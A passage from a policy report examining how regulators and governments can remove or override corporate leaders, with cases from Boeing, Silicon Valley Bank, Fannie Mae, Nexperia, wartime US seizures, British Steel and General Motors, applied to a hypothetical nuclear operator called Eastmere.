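Muilenburg's exit is the best evidence that the FAA did not need the power to remove executives. Boeing could not deliver its most important product, and the directors acted eleven days after the FAA publicly rebuked him. They had their own reasons to act, and nobody had to prove misconduct. In 2024, Calhoun announced his departure two months after the FAA capped 737 MAX production. In both cases the directors probably acted faster than a regulator could have through a formal removal, since a contested hearing to remove a banker can take years.

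The objection is that 346 people had died before the first change of leadership, and that the second came only after another serious accident. Muilenburg also kept his job for more than a year after the Lion Air crash. A power of removal would have helped only if the FAA had been willing to use it in those months. That seems unlikely, because the agency already had the power to ground the MAX and let it keep flying despite an internal estimate of about 15 more fatal crashes.

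A power to approve the next chief executive might have made more difference. In December 2019 the directors who had overseen Muilenburg chose one of their own, Calhoun, to succeed him, and the FAA had no say. A regulator with a veto could at least have asked Calhoun what he had done about safety during his ten years on the board. The regulator might well have approved him anyway, because he had no disciplinary record and many people wanted an experienced leader in a crisis.

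The first change of chief executive did not fix Boeing's production problems. Under Calhoun, the FAA took over issuing airworthiness certificates for the 787, and then the door plug failed. Ortberg's record looks better so far. Boeing reports that it has cut rework in final assembly by 40% since the start of 2025. Ortberg has said that the Renton factory cannot reach 57 aircraft a month with its current safety and quality processes, so he is adding a production line instead of speeding up the existing ones.

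Kelly Ortberg cannot take all the credit for Boeing's improvement. Before he became chief executive, the company had already sent the FAA its plan for improving quality and agreed to buy Spirit AeroSystems. He has also worked under a production cap, with federal inspectors in the factories, so nobody knows how he would have run the company without those constraints.

The special audit suggests that earlier factory audits would be a simpler remedy than giving regulators power over a firm's leaders. The FAA took less than two months to identify 97 alleged breaches, many of which had presumably existed before the accident. It could have done the same audit a year earlier under its existing powers.

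## Putting a firm under temporary outside management

When Boeing's directors pushed out Dennis Muilenburg, they chose a fellow director to succeed him. A state can avoid that by displacing the directors too, as American financial law allows through conservatorship and receivership.

### Conservators and receivers

A conservator and a receiver both take over the powers of a firm's shareholders, directors and officers, so neither needs the board's consent. A conservator at Eastmere would hire managers, inspect the pipes and eventually hand the company back to its shareholders. A receiver would sell the reactor to another operator, pay the creditors in an order fixed by law and close what remained of the company. The shareholders would get any money left after that, but there is usually none.

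The outside manager of an American bank is normally the FDIC. Before Congress created it, most failed state banks went through ordinary insolvency proceedings, according to a handbook chapter by the FDIC. In an ordinary corporate bankruptcy, the existing managers often stay and reorganise the company under a judge's supervision, but the FDIC replaces a bank's managers and does not need a judge's permission first. It also has what the Congressional Research Service (2010) calls "superpowers", such as the right to repudiate a failed bank's contracts.

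Besides insolvency, the legal grounds for appointing a conservator or receiver for a bank include being unable to pay depositors, concealing records, wilfully violating a regulator's order and being in an "unsafe or unsound condition" to do business. A regulator could therefore legally displace the managers of a solvent bank, but regulators usually wait until a bank is nearly insolvent, partly because the owners of a solvent bank have much more reason to challenge the takeover in court.

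The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added a separate receivership for large financial groups whose collapse could threaten the whole economy. The Treasury secretary decides whether to use it, after consulting the president and normally on the recommendation of the Federal Reserve and the FDIC. Section 206 then requires the FDIC to ensure the removal of the managers and directors "responsible for the failed condition" of the company. The FDIC does not have to establish misconduct and culpability, as it would to ban a banker from the industry. But the act does not define "responsible", so it is unclear whether a finance chief who argued against a disastrous investment and lost would have to go. No court has settled this, because the government has never used the procedure.

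### Silicon Valley Bank, 8 to 27 March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups, and most of its deposits were above the FDIC's $250,000 insurance limit. It had put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose.

On the afternoon of Wednesday 8 March the bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and planned to raise new capital. Venture capital investors began telling the companies they had funded to move their cash. On Thursday the chief executive, Greg Becker, asked clients to stay calm. By the end of the day they had withdrawn $42 billion, about a quarter of the bank's deposits, leaving the bank with a negative cash balance of nearly $1 billion. Customers were expected to withdraw another $100 billion on Friday.

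California's financial regulator closed the bank on Friday morning, less than two days after the announcement, and appointed the FDIC as receiver. Becker and the directors immediately lost control. The FDIC at first promised prompt access only to insured deposits, which left thousands of companies unsure how they would pay their staff. On Sunday evening the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC announced that they would protect all depositors but not shareholders, and that the bank's senior managers had been removed.

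On Monday 13 March the FDIC moved the deposits and nearly all the assets into a bridge bank, a temporary bank that it controls while it looks for a buyer. By law, such a bank can operate for two years, with up to three one-year extensions. The FDIC chose Tim Mayopoulos, a former chief executive of the mortgage company Fannie Mae, to run the bridge bank. It also offered employees 45 days of work at one and a half times their normal pay, so most of the people who knew the customers and computer systems stayed. On 26 March First Citizens, a North Carolina bank, agreed to buy the bridge bank's deposits and loans, and the branches opened under its ownership the next day.

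Seventeen days is remarkably quick for replacing the leaders and owners of a bank that size, but it was expensive. The FDIC initially estimated the cost to its insurance fund at about $20 billion, and First Citizens bought about $72 billion of assets at a discount of $16.5 billion. Officials also had to improvise the most important decision, to cover uninsured deposits, over a weekend.

The takeover came too late to prevent the failure. The Federal Reserve (2023) put the bank's board and management first among the causes, but also found that its own supervisors had not done enough about the weaknesses they identified. Its review is little help in judging the receivership because, according to the preface, it does not cover events after 8 March. A conservator appointed a year earlier might have sold the bonds at a smaller loss. But at that time the bank comfortably met its capital requirements,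 since the rules let it ignore most of the unrealised losses on its bonds. Becker could have told a judge that it was among the better capitalised banks in the country.

### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from lenders and guarantee investors against losses on them. Congress created both, but private shareholders owned them. By 2008 they owned or guaranteed more than $5 trillion of mortgages, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Institution Insolvency*, and house prices were falling. That July, Congress set up a new regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), and modelled its powers over failing companies on the FDIC's.

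The FHFA put Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac into conservatorship on 6 September 2008, with the consent of their boards. It replaced Fannie Mae's chief executive, Daniel Mudd, with Herbert Allison, a former president of Merrill Lynch. At Freddie Mac, David Moffett, who had been finance chief of U.S. Bancorp, took over from Richard Syron. The agency found capable outsiders within days but could not keep them. Moffett resigned after about six months, and Allison soon left for a job at the Treasury. A conservator can overrule the chief executive on anything, and the pay is politically sensitive, which makes the job less attractive.

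As conservator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) may do what is needed to make the companies sound and solvent and to preserve their assets. The Treasury promised to cover their losses in exchange for preferred shares and the right to buy 79.9% of each company's common stock. In 2012 the FHFA and the Treasury changed the terms so that nearly all future profits went to the Treasury. The companies soon became very profitable. They had drawn about $191 billion from the Treasury and eventually paid it over $300 billion in dividends.

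Shareholders sued, arguing that a conservator must preserve a company's assets and so cannot give away all its profits. In *Collins v. Yellen* (2021), the Supreme Court rejected this claim. The law lets the FHFA act in its own interests as well as the companies', and the court read that to include the public's interests. The law also bars judges from restraining the agency when it acts within its powers as conservator. An owner who loses a company in this way therefore has little chance of persuading a court to review how the conservator runs it.

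The shareholders did win on another point, as the court held that Congress could not protect the FHFA's director from dismissal by the president. President Biden replaced the director the same day. The president can now dismiss at will the person with ultimate authority over both companies. In March 2025 a new director, Bill Pulte, replaced many of the companies' board members and made himself chair of both boards. Freddie Mac also lost its chief executive that month. The power that the agency had used in 2008 to restore two companies running out of capital let a political appointee choose their leaders in 2025, when both were profitable.

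Both companies were still in conservatorship in 2025, 17 years after it began. Officials had presented it as temporary in 2008, but the law set no end date. Under the U.S. Code, once either company becomes critically short of capital, the director must decide within 30 days, and at least every 30 days after that, whether it meets the test for mandatory receivership. The agency has no similar deadline for explaining why a profitable company still needs a conservator.

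The lack of a deadline mattered more because no one in power wanted to end the conservatorships. The Treasury was collecting large dividends, and home buyers benefited from a mortgage market that investors assumed the government would support. Congress debated several replacements for the two companies and passed none. The 2012 terms also kept the companies from building up the capital they needed to stand alone, until the government began relaxing those terms in 2019. There was also no buyer for half of the American mortgage market, whereas the FHFA could have sold a small bank within weeks.

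### Nexperia and the Dutch minister

Silicon Valley Bank and the mortgage companies were in financial trouble, and regulators had detailed laws for taking them over. Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips for cars and electronics, is a better test of replacing a firm's leaders outside finance. It had customers, factories and revenue. The Dutch state was worried about the supply of chips rather than accidents, but it faced the same practical problem as a safety regulator that distrusts the leaders of a working company.

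Wingtech, a Chinese company founded by Zhang Xuezheng, had bought Nexperia in stages from 2018, and Zhang was Nexperia's chief executive. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, issued an order under the Goods Availability Act. He explained in a letter to parliament dated 14 October, the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025), that Zhang was improperly moving production capacity, money and intellectual property to a foreign company that Zhang owned outside Nexperia. Zhang has denied the allegations, according to DutchNews.nl (2026).

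The act dates from 1952 and deals with keeping essential goods available in an emergency. For example, a minister can order a company not to move or use up goods. According to the law firm Loyens & Loeff's *Government intervention*, nobody had used this power before. The order barred Nexperia from changing its assets, intellectual property, operations or staff for a year. Ordinary production could continue, and the minister could block decisions that might harm the company's capacity, knowledge or survival in Europe.

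The order gave the minister a standing power to override the company's decisions. It did not dismiss anyone or let the minister manage the business, and Zhang was still chief executive the day after it took effect. In a second letter, dated 19 November, the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs fairly described the state's role as that of a supervisor, and said some press reports were incorrect in saying the Netherlands had seized control of the company.

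### The Enterprise Chamber

A court then removed Zhang from control of Nexperia. On 1 October, some of the company's other directors asked the Enterprise Chamber, a division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that handles disputes within companies, to investigate how Nexperia was being run. The trade publication Just Auto reports that the court suspended Zhang that day. The court confirmed the suspension on 7 October after an emergency hearing, according to Nexperia's *Update on company developments* (2025). The court also appointed an outside director with a casting vote and transferred all but one of Nexperia's shares to an administrator.

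| | Minister's order | Court's measures |
|---|---|---|
| Who started it | The minister | Directors of Nexperia |
| On what finding | A threat to the supply of chips and to economic security | Valid reasons to doubt that the company was properly run |
| Effect on the leaders | All kept their posts, but the minister could block decisions | The chief executive lost his powers, and the owner lost its majority of votes |
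| When it ends | After one year at most; the minister suspended it on 19 November 2025 | When the court decides that the measures are no longer necessary |

Wingtech still owns the shares. The court left Wingtech's Hong Kong subsidiary, Yuching, with one share so that Yuching could attend shareholders' meetings and receive information. The arrangement is in substance a conservatorship, although no public official runs the company.

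Wingtech doubts that the two interventions were separate, and appealed partly because of the state's role in the case. The state joined the proceedings to explain the order and the public interests at stake, and one of the court's concerns was that Nexperia had not kept its commitments to the ministry. But the ministry did not bring the case, and the court also had evidence about a conflict of interest and the planned dismissal of European managers. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*, an English summary of a later ruling, says the minister's order played no role in that decision.

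In a debate in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, a member of the Volt party asked whether the minister's order would have been enough without the court. The order might have stopped Zhang from moving machines or dismissing colleagues, but officials would have had to spend a year examining the decisions of a chief executive they distrusted and who knew the business far better than they did. The court put people in charge who had no reason to hide such decisions, and this helped the minister withdraw. When he suspended his order, he cited the court's measures as one reason he was confident that the public interest would be safe.

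### China's response and a divided company

Nexperia makes most of its silicon wafers, the discs from which chips are cut, in Germany and Britain. It ships them to its factories in China, Malaysia and the Philippines, which cut, package and test the chips. On 4 October 2025, before the public knew about the minister's order, China required licences for exports from Nexperia's Chinese sites.

Chips quickly ran short. Honda had to halt production of some cars, according to The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*. The United States and China announced an arrangement to resume exports on 1 November. By 19 November Karremans was satisfied that China was granting export permission, and he suspended his order. Nexperia still had to report any transfer of production equipment or knowledge between its sites.

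Wingtech did not get Nexperia back when the Dutch government lifted its order, because the court's measures remained in force, as Yicai Global's *Wingtech Hasn’t Fully Regained Control of Nexperia Despite Dutch Gov’t Lifting Order* reported at the time. The company also remained divided. The Chinese unit accused the Dutch head office of cutting off its wafers, and head office said the unit was ignoring instructions.

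On 11 February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered a full investigation and kept Zhang suspended. It said a rift had developed after its own measures the previous October and had severely disrupted production. It nevertheless continued those measures because it thought Nexperia needed managers who were free from the dispute between its divisions and with its shareholder. If the investigation leads to a finding of mismanagement, the court can dismiss directors permanently and annul decisions.

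Meanwhile, the Chinese unit was becoming a separate business. After employees there lost access to their accounts in March, it built its own information systems, according to Wingtech filings reported in *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* by Global Times, a Chinese state media outlet. In May, Wingtech sued Nexperia and its managers in a Dongguan court, seeking 8 billion yuan and the return of its control of Nexperia. The court has frozen about 2.1 billion yuan of assets belonging to Nexperia and an affiliated equipment maker.

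Wingtech is also preparing an arbitration case against the Dutch state over losses it puts at more than $8 billion. Techzine's *Wingtech demands billions from the Dutch due to Nexperia interference* reports a lawyer's view that Wingtech is unlikely to recover the full amount, partly because the state can argue that the court caused the damage. The separation between minister and court could therefore save Dutch taxpayers a great deal of money, but it leaves an owner who has lost control facing two institutions that can each blame the other.

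In November 2026 Nexperia sued Wingtech, Zhang and two of its own Chinese entities, accusing them of building a competing supply chain in China, according to The Standard's *Nexperia sues Wingtech and its founder, demanding compensation for damages*. Wingtech puts the claim at $2 billion and rejects it. Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026) reports that a Dutch court has also granted an injunction protecting Nexperia's intellectual property in the EU.

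On 11 November the Enterprise Chamber went further and ordered Wingtech not to obstruct Nexperia's business. Wingtech must also withdraw claims it filed in China and faces penalties of up to €300 million if it disobeys, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs in Nexperia Control*. Wingtech plans to appeal and says the ruling has no legal effect in China, as Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026) reports.

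Karremans argues that without his order Nexperia's European production would soon have disappeared. If so, the intervention achieved its main aim, since the European factories still belong to a working company. But it also caused the shortage it was meant to prevent, at least for a few months, and neither the minister nor the judges have restored control over the Chinese plants. A Dutch judge can transfer the voting rights attached to Nexperia's shares overnight, but the staff in Dongguan can still take instructions from someone else.

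The temporary arrangement may lead to a permanent one. According to Wingtech, the court-appointed managers have proposed that it keep the Chinese operations while outside investors take majority control of the rest. Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* quotes the company calling their conduct "an expropriation of Wingtech's legitimate investment". Wingtech is not neutral, and a split may now be the only workable outcome. But managers appointed to preserve a company would then be dividing it up, which is closer to what a receiver does.

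### What a takeover needs

Bank takeovers work as well as they do largely because of preparation. Dodd-Frank requires the biggest banking groups to file resolution plans, which describe how each could fail without bringing down others. A plan identifies the operations that must not stop, the staff and computer systems they depend on, and the businesses that could be sold. It is bound to be wrong in places, but officials who have read it already know, for example, which subsidiary employs the payments team. A plan for Nexperia would have had to cover what to do if the Chinese factories stopped following head office's instructions.

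Eastmere presumably has detailed plans for a reactor accident and none for a forced change of management. A government that removed the company's leaders would need to know which contracts let suppliers withdraw, who could approve spending on the first day, and which other nuclear company could lend it a chief executive. Finding a successor is easier in banking, where skills transfer well and the FDIC can call on retired executives. A company with unusual technology may have only a handful of qualified candidates, most of whom already work for it or its competitors.

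Eastmere's licensed operators would probably stay. Highly paid specialists who can find another job in a week are harder to keep, especially if they are loyal to the chief executive who has just lost her post. The FDIC's offer of extra pay worked for a few weeks at a bank that was about to be sold, but it would be an expensive way to keep a research team for years.

Funding is a less obvious difficulty. A solvent company can pay its own wages, so an outside manager may not need a rescue fund at first. But if the manager finds that the technology is unsafe and stops using it, the company's income stops too. The FDIC can cover such losses from an insurance fund that banks pay into. Eastmere has no equivalent, and its shareholders would demand compensation because the company had value when the state took control.

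The largest gap concerns what should trigger outside management. Bank regulators can act on a shortage of capital or an unpaid depositor, though Silicon Valley Bank's capital ratios gave little warning. No single ratio shows that a reactor's management has become dangerous. The Dutch test, which requires valid reasons to doubt that a company is properly managed, can apply to a solvent company, but it has led to more than a year of litigation over whether the doubts were justified. A legislature could instead list events that experts can verify, such as a missed safety inspection followed by a refusal to shut down. Eastmere's chief executive would meet the first condition in March but could avoid the second by shutting down the reactor when the regulator asked.

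## Emergency seizure and direct orders

A seizure is narrower than a conservatorship. The state takes possession of a particular plant and operates it, but the company keeps its board and the shareholders keep their shares. At Eastmere, a seizure would put a government official in charge of the reactor, whereas an override would only change the inspection date.

A government that seizes a plant has to decide who will run it. It can bring in a new manager or tell the existing managers to carry on in its name. American presidents did both in the 1940s and early 1950s, depending on what they thought the problem was.

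### The Navy takes over Brewster

The Brewster Aeronautical Corporation made aircraft for the US Navy, which ordered 140 of its new dive bombers in December 1940. Brewster planned to finish the first ones by mid-February 1942 at a plant in Johnsville, Pennsylvania. According to *History of NADC, 1941-1980*, a history of the naval research centre later based there, Brewster had delivered none when President Roosevelt told the Navy to take immediate control.

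Roosevelt seized Brewster on 18 April 1942, after what the U.S. Naval Institute's *Historic Aircraft's Lackluster Performance Part II* (2017) describes as financial, labour and management problems. Captain George Westervelt, who took command three days later, gave "dissatisfaction with management" as the reason. Roosevelt was therefore responding to something close to a leadership failure, though he feared a shortage of aircraft rather than an accident.

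The Navy held the plants for about a month. On 20 May Roosevelt ordered it to give them up because he had found that private managers would now run them in a way consistent with the war effort, as the Wanganui Chronicle's *Under Private Operation* (1942) reported. But the new managers did not last, and in 1943 the Navy persuaded the shipbuilder Henry Kaiser to run the company without pay. He resigned about a year later and declared the production emergency over, although Brewster had completed only a third of its contract for Corsair fighters. His resignation left the company needing new management for the sixth time in two years, according to TIME's *Aviation*.

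Kaiser told the shareholders that Brewster was making money after two years of losses. Two days later, the Navy halved Brewster's only contract, which was for Corsairs, according to TIME. The Navy cancelled the rest on 1 July 1944, and Brewster went out of business.

Output rose after the seizure. Brewster built 771 of the dive bombers, including a version for Britain, but the U.S. Naval Institute found no record that anyone flew one in combat. Better managers can get a factory working within a year or two, but they can't easily fix a poor design already in production. The Navy could buy Corsairs from two other manufacturers, so by 1944 it no longer needed Brewster. It could remove the people it distrusted within days, but it never found replacements who would stay. Management changed every few months, so few leaders can have been there long enough to learn the business.

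### Montgomery Ward's chairman

In 1944 Sewell Avery, chairman of the retailer Montgomery Ward, refused to obey a federal order to extend the company's contract with a union. That April, President Roosevelt sent the Commerce Department to take over the company's Chicago premises. Avery would not leave his office, so two soldiers carried him out. In *Remembering the Montgomery Ward Seizure*, Waxman and Weitzman (2020) call the episode a stark reminder of what wartime power over industry looked like.

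The government wanted Avery to obey its orders, not to lose his job, although the photograph of soldiers carrying him suggests a dismissal. It had no complaint about how well he ran the shops. Officials returned the premises within weeks, and Avery went back to work. The Army seized more of the company's property that December and kept it until the autumn of 1945. Avery stayed on as chairman until 1955.

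Deciding when to end a seizure is easier if a labour dispute caused it. *Executive Order 9435* (Roosevelt, 1944), which told the Navy to take over another manufacturer's plants that April, required it to return them within sixty days of production recovering to its level before the dispute. That test would have made no sense at Brewster, which was seized because of its earlier level of production.

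### Why the Supreme Court stopped Truman

In April 1952, during the Korean War, steelworkers were about to strike. President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills. Sawyer asked the companies' presidents to stay and run the mills for the United States. The steel companies sued anyway, because they expected the government to raise wages while it was in charge.

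The Supreme Court ruled against Truman's seizure of the steel mills by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Black, writing for the court, reasoned that a president's power must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. No statute authorised the seizure, and in 1947 Congress had considered and rejected allowing seizures to deal with strikes. Black also held that the president could not use his command of the armed forces to take private property to keep production going in a labour dispute. The workers then went on strike for more than seven weeks.

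Justice Jackson agreed with the result, and courts now rely on his separate opinion more than on Black's. He sorted presidential actions by what Congress has done:

- If Congress has authorised the action, expressly or by implication, the president's power is at its greatest.
- If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president acts in a "zone of twilight", where the answer may depend on events more than on legal theory.
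- If the action conflicts with what Congress has decided, the president's power is at its "lowest ebb", and he can rely only on powers that the Constitution puts beyond Congress's reach.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the last group because Congress had passed several laws on when the government could take over property and Truman had not followed any of them. A president who sent soldiers to Eastmere would probably face the same objection, because Congress has already given the NRC the power to take possession of a reactor and specified the findings it must make first.

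### What American law still allows

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to put orders that promote national defence ahead of their other work. The act defines "national defence" broadly, to include energy and critical infrastructure. In March 2020, President Trump used it to make General Motors give priority to a federal contract for ventilators. A company that wilfully refuses commits a crime, though the maximum penalty is only a year in prison and a $10,000 fine.

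A priority order under the Defense Production Act changes what a factory makes first, but the company still runs the factory. The regulations let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, which limits how far officials can use the act to demand a new kind of product. The Pentagon threatened to use the act in its 2026 dispute with the AI developer Anthropic. The act originally allowed the government to requisition property too, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. The power to set priorities is also temporary and lasts only while Congress keeps renewing it.

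The U.S. president still has a power to seize plants under section 3816 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, which comes from a 1948 conscription law. He can place a compulsory order for goods that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces or the nuclear weapons programme. If the company "refuses or fails" to fill the order properly, he can take immediate possession of the plant and have a government agency run it. Because the section covers failure as well as refusal, a firm that is trying its best, as Brewster may have been, could still lose its plant.

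The NRC's powers over reactors do not depend on a government order for goods. Besides the two powers to take possession described earlier, a wartime provision of the Atomic Energy Act lets the NRC order a licensee to operate its reactor, or enter the plant and operate the reactor directly.

| | Trigger | Compensation | Reach over executives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | The president considers an order necessary or appropriate for national defence | The price of the goods | None |
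| 50 U.S.C. 3816 | A company refuses or fails to fill a compulsory military order | Fair payment for goods, and rent for the plant | The agency decides who runs the plant |
| Atomic Energy Act, after revocation | The public, or the government's own nuclear production, needs the plant to keep running | Just compensation for using it | The NRC decides who runs the plant |
| Atomic Energy Act, emergency entry | Extreme importance to national security or to public health and safety | Just compensation for using it | The NRC decides who runs the plant |
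| Atomic Energy Act, wartime | Congress has declared war or a national emergency, and defence requires it | Just compensation for damage | The NRC can decide who runs the plant |

None of these statutes mentions dismissing a company's chief executive. An agency in possession of the company can refuse her orders and keep her off the site, but only the directors can take away her title. She would be back in charge the day the agency left, as Avery was.

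### Why Parliament passed a law in one day

The British government had no such powers over the steel industry until 12 April 2025. British Steel's works at Scunthorpe, in Lincolnshire, has the country's last two working blast furnaces. Jingye, a Chinese company, had owned British Steel since 2020 and said it was losing £700,000 a day. On 25 March 2025, Jingye turned down a government offer of £500 million towards replacing the furnaces with electric ones, and two days later British Steel began consulting its workers about closure.

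Officials did not want to stop the closure. *Investigation into the government's intervention in British Steel's Scunthorpe site* (2026), by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, quotes their advice to ministers on 28 March that there was "no affordable solution to maintain steel-making at Scunthorpe". In 2023 they had also found that the national security arguments for keeping blast furnaces were "not substantiated".

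Three days after that advice, the business department learned that someone was cancelling or diverting the plant's orders of raw materials. Stocks were only a few days from their minimum level. A blast furnace that runs out of material cools down, and restarting it is difficult and expensive. The government offered to buy the materials itself but could not reach an agreement with Jingye. Ministers recalled Parliament from its Easter break on a Saturday, and the bill became law the same day.

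The haste was easier to justify than the policy. Letting the furnaces go out would have been very hard to reverse, while keeping them lit left the government free to close them after a few months' consideration. But nobody had time to assess whether the rescue was feasible or good value, so the department's top civil servant needed a formal instruction from the minister before he could spend the money.

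### What ministers can order

Under the *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025*, the business secretary can give directions to a steelmaker if he considers that the company has stopped, or may stop, using particular equipment in England and that its continued use is in the public interest. He does not have to find misconduct or insolvency. The directions must aim at the "continued and safe use" of the equipment. They can require the company to sign contracts, make payments, stay out of insolvency proceedings, exercise a management function in a particular way, or appoint officers.

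If the company disobeys, or the minister thinks it might, he can do anything for that purpose that the company could do. That includes entering the site by force, appointing officers and taking over any management function. The government can recover the cost from the company or from other companies in its group. A director who disobeys a direction without a reasonable excuse faces up to two years in prison. Anyone who obeys one is protected from being sued for it.

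The act therefore starts with an override, but the minister can move to displacement on their own judgement, without a court. It gives the government more power over the choice of executives than any of the American statutes do. Its compensation terms are also vaguer, since ministers "may" set up a scheme, whereas American law requires payment.

The Constitution Society's *Anything but Ironclad* criticises the directions as "disguised legislation", because ministers can issue them without Parliament's scrutiny. The government promised to update Parliament every four weeks, according to Hansard's *British Steel* (2025). These updates inform MPs of ministers' actions but don't give them a vote. But a minister who had to seek a vote on each shipment of iron ore would not have kept the furnaces alight. A time limit, which the act lacks, would have slowed ministers less than a series of votes.

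### Scunthorpe under government control

Officials and their advisers from the accounting firm EY reached the plant on the evening of 12 April. The government barred Jingye's representatives from the site and the company's accounts. Two days later British Steel announced an interim chief executive, Allan Bell, and a chief commercial officer. The National Audit Office describes these as the company's own appointments and does not say ministers ordered them. That distinction may have made little practical difference, since the owner was shut out and officials were on site.

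On 25 April the plant was one day away from its minimum stock of iron ore pellets. A ship arrived on 30 April, and stocks later recovered. By the end of January 2026 ministers had issued 17 instructions, on matters such as the furnaces, safety, staff and funding. The workforce had grown from 3,683 permanent employees to 4,052, and the company was hiring apprentices again.

The intervention kept the plant open, but production fell short of the plan almost every week, partly because old equipment kept breaking down. By late May 2025 the plant had recorded 9.83 safety incidents per million hours that year, compared with an industry average of 5.54, and an eruption of molten steel had injured an employee. Most of those months came before the intervention, so the figure is weak evidence of how the new managers performed. But in March 2026 the National Audit Office still could not find a demonstrable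 improvement in incident rates.

The government had spent £377 million by the end of January, including about £1.2 million a day in funding for the company. Jingye had reported a much smaller daily loss, though the two figures do not measure quite the same thing. The department expected the total to pass £640 million by June. Its analysts had estimated that closure could cost the local economy up to £802 million over five years, or about £302 million if taxpayers spent £253 million on helping the area. Letting the works close and helping the town looks cheaper on those numbers, but they leave out the value of making steel at home and the £300 million that closure might have cost the national railway company, British Steel's largest known customer. Even so, the government could have made this comparison before it committed itself, and it had most of the figures by January 2025.

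### From control to ownership

Ministers had promised to repeal the 2025 act as quickly as possible but used it for 15 months. They could not find a buyer, according to The Irish Times' *Britain nationalises British Steel in bid to safeguard domestic steelmaking* (2026), and in May 2026 they announced a bill to take ownership. On 9 June, MPs debated the bill's repeal of the emergency powers, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Bill*.

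The new act became law on 15 July 2026, and the government took over the shares the next day. A minister apologised to the Commons because the transfer had taken effect before MPs saw the regulations behind it. According to Westminster Brief's *British Steel*, he said the government had wanted to act outside working hours because of the commercial and diplomatic sensitivities. British Steel's board now includes two civil servants, and Bell is still interim chief executive.

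An independent assessor will decide how much compensation Jingye is due, and the business secretary, Peter Kyle, has said it could be zero, according to NDTV's *UK Nationalises British Steel, Takes Control From China's Jingye*. A company that loses money every day may be worth nothing to a buyer. Jingye replies that it invested heavily in British Steel and that Britain owes it for all its losses. It has started consultations under an investment treaty, as Global Times' *China's Jingye Group demands full compensation from UK over British Steel nationalization* (2026) reports, and it repeated its demand in August, according to Arnoldi's *Chinese steelmaker Jingye warns UK government may deter more international investment* (2026).

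### Keeping a plant running and shutting it down

Governments have mostly written seizure powers for companies that produce too little. Eastmere's chief executive, by contrast, wants to keep selling electricity when she ought to stop. Neither a priority order under the Defense Production Act nor a seizure to fill a military contract would help. The British act is only slightly more useful. It lets a minister direct a company not to use a furnace in a particular way, but only to secure the furnace's continued and safe use, so the minister probably could not rely on it to close a dangerous furnace permanently.

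Stopping production usually takes much less power than keeping it going. Under a 1974 law, British safety inspectors can issue a prohibition notice, which can take effect at once, against any work activity they think involves a risk of serious injury. An inspector only needs to know enough to see the danger, while the minister at Scunthorpe had to find raw materials, pay wages and recruit a chief executive, and needed £1.2 million a day.

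There is also good reason to give the two powers to different people. A minister who has taken over a plant to protect its output will be embarrassed if it closes, and he may come to see a safety inspector the way Eastmere's chief executive does. British inspectors work for a separate agency, the Health and Safety Executive, and taking control of a steelworks does not give the business secretary authority over their notices.

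Some plants still need work after they shut down. Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat, and workers have to cool it long after the company stops selling electricity. If the NRC closed Eastmere's reactor, it would have to trust the managers it had just overruled to pay for that work, or be ready to take possession and do it itself.

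## Using public ownership to choose leaders

Ownership gives a government more control than seizure does, because a government that owns most of a company's shares can choose its directors, as Britain has been able to do at British Steel since July 2026. It can do this without proving misconduct or waiting for an emergency. But to get the shares, it usually has to buy them, lend the company money or give the company something else it badly wants.

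### How lenders and shareholders influence appointments

A lender has no vote on who runs a company, but it can refuse to lend until the company changes its leaders, and a company about to run out of cash will probably agree. A lender can also write conditions into the loan, such as requiring its approval for large purchases.

A shareholder's influence depends on its votes and the rights attached to its shares. A majority is enough to elect the board. A government with a passive minority stake owns a small part of the company and promises not to interfere in how it is run. A golden share carries special vetoes or board rights but may have no financial value. Governments have usually kept golden shares in companies they were privatising. Holland & Knight (2025) cite Britain's share in BAE Systems and France's in Thales, both defence companies.

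An owner's share of a company can differ widely from its power to choose directors. The Congressional Oversight Panel's *The Use of TARP Funds in the Support and Reorganization* (2009), a report by the body that monitored America's financial rescue fund, describes how Chrysler emerged from bankruptcy. The US Treasury received about 10% of the new company and named four of its nine directors, while a trust for retired workers' health care received about 68% but could name only one.

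### How General Motors lost its chief executive

General Motors (GM) was running out of cash in December 2008. The House of Representatives passed a bill to lend money to GM and Chrysler, but the Senate blocked it. The Bush administration then lent GM $13.4 billion from the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), which Congress had created to buy assets from "any financial institution". GM had to submit a plan for becoming profitable, and the government had until 31 March 2009 to judge it.

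Steven Rattner, a private equity investor, led the review for President Obama with Ron Bloom, a former investment banker. Rattner (2009), in *Steven Rattner*, describes GM's finance operation as perhaps the weakest his team had ever seen in a major company. The loan required the Treasury to approve any unusual transaction above $100 million, and GM's requests contained little sound analysis. The company had used $21 billion of cash in a year and was using another $13 billion in the first quarter of 2009. Rattner thought it obvious that the managers responsible could not stay.

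In mid-March Rattner sounded out GM's chief executive, Rick Wagoner. Wagoner said he was prepared to leave if it would help save GM, but neither he nor the board thought it would. According to the Lincoln Daily News (2009), on 27 March Rattner asked him to step aside, and he agreed. Wagoner asked whether the government also planned to fire the head of the autoworkers' union.

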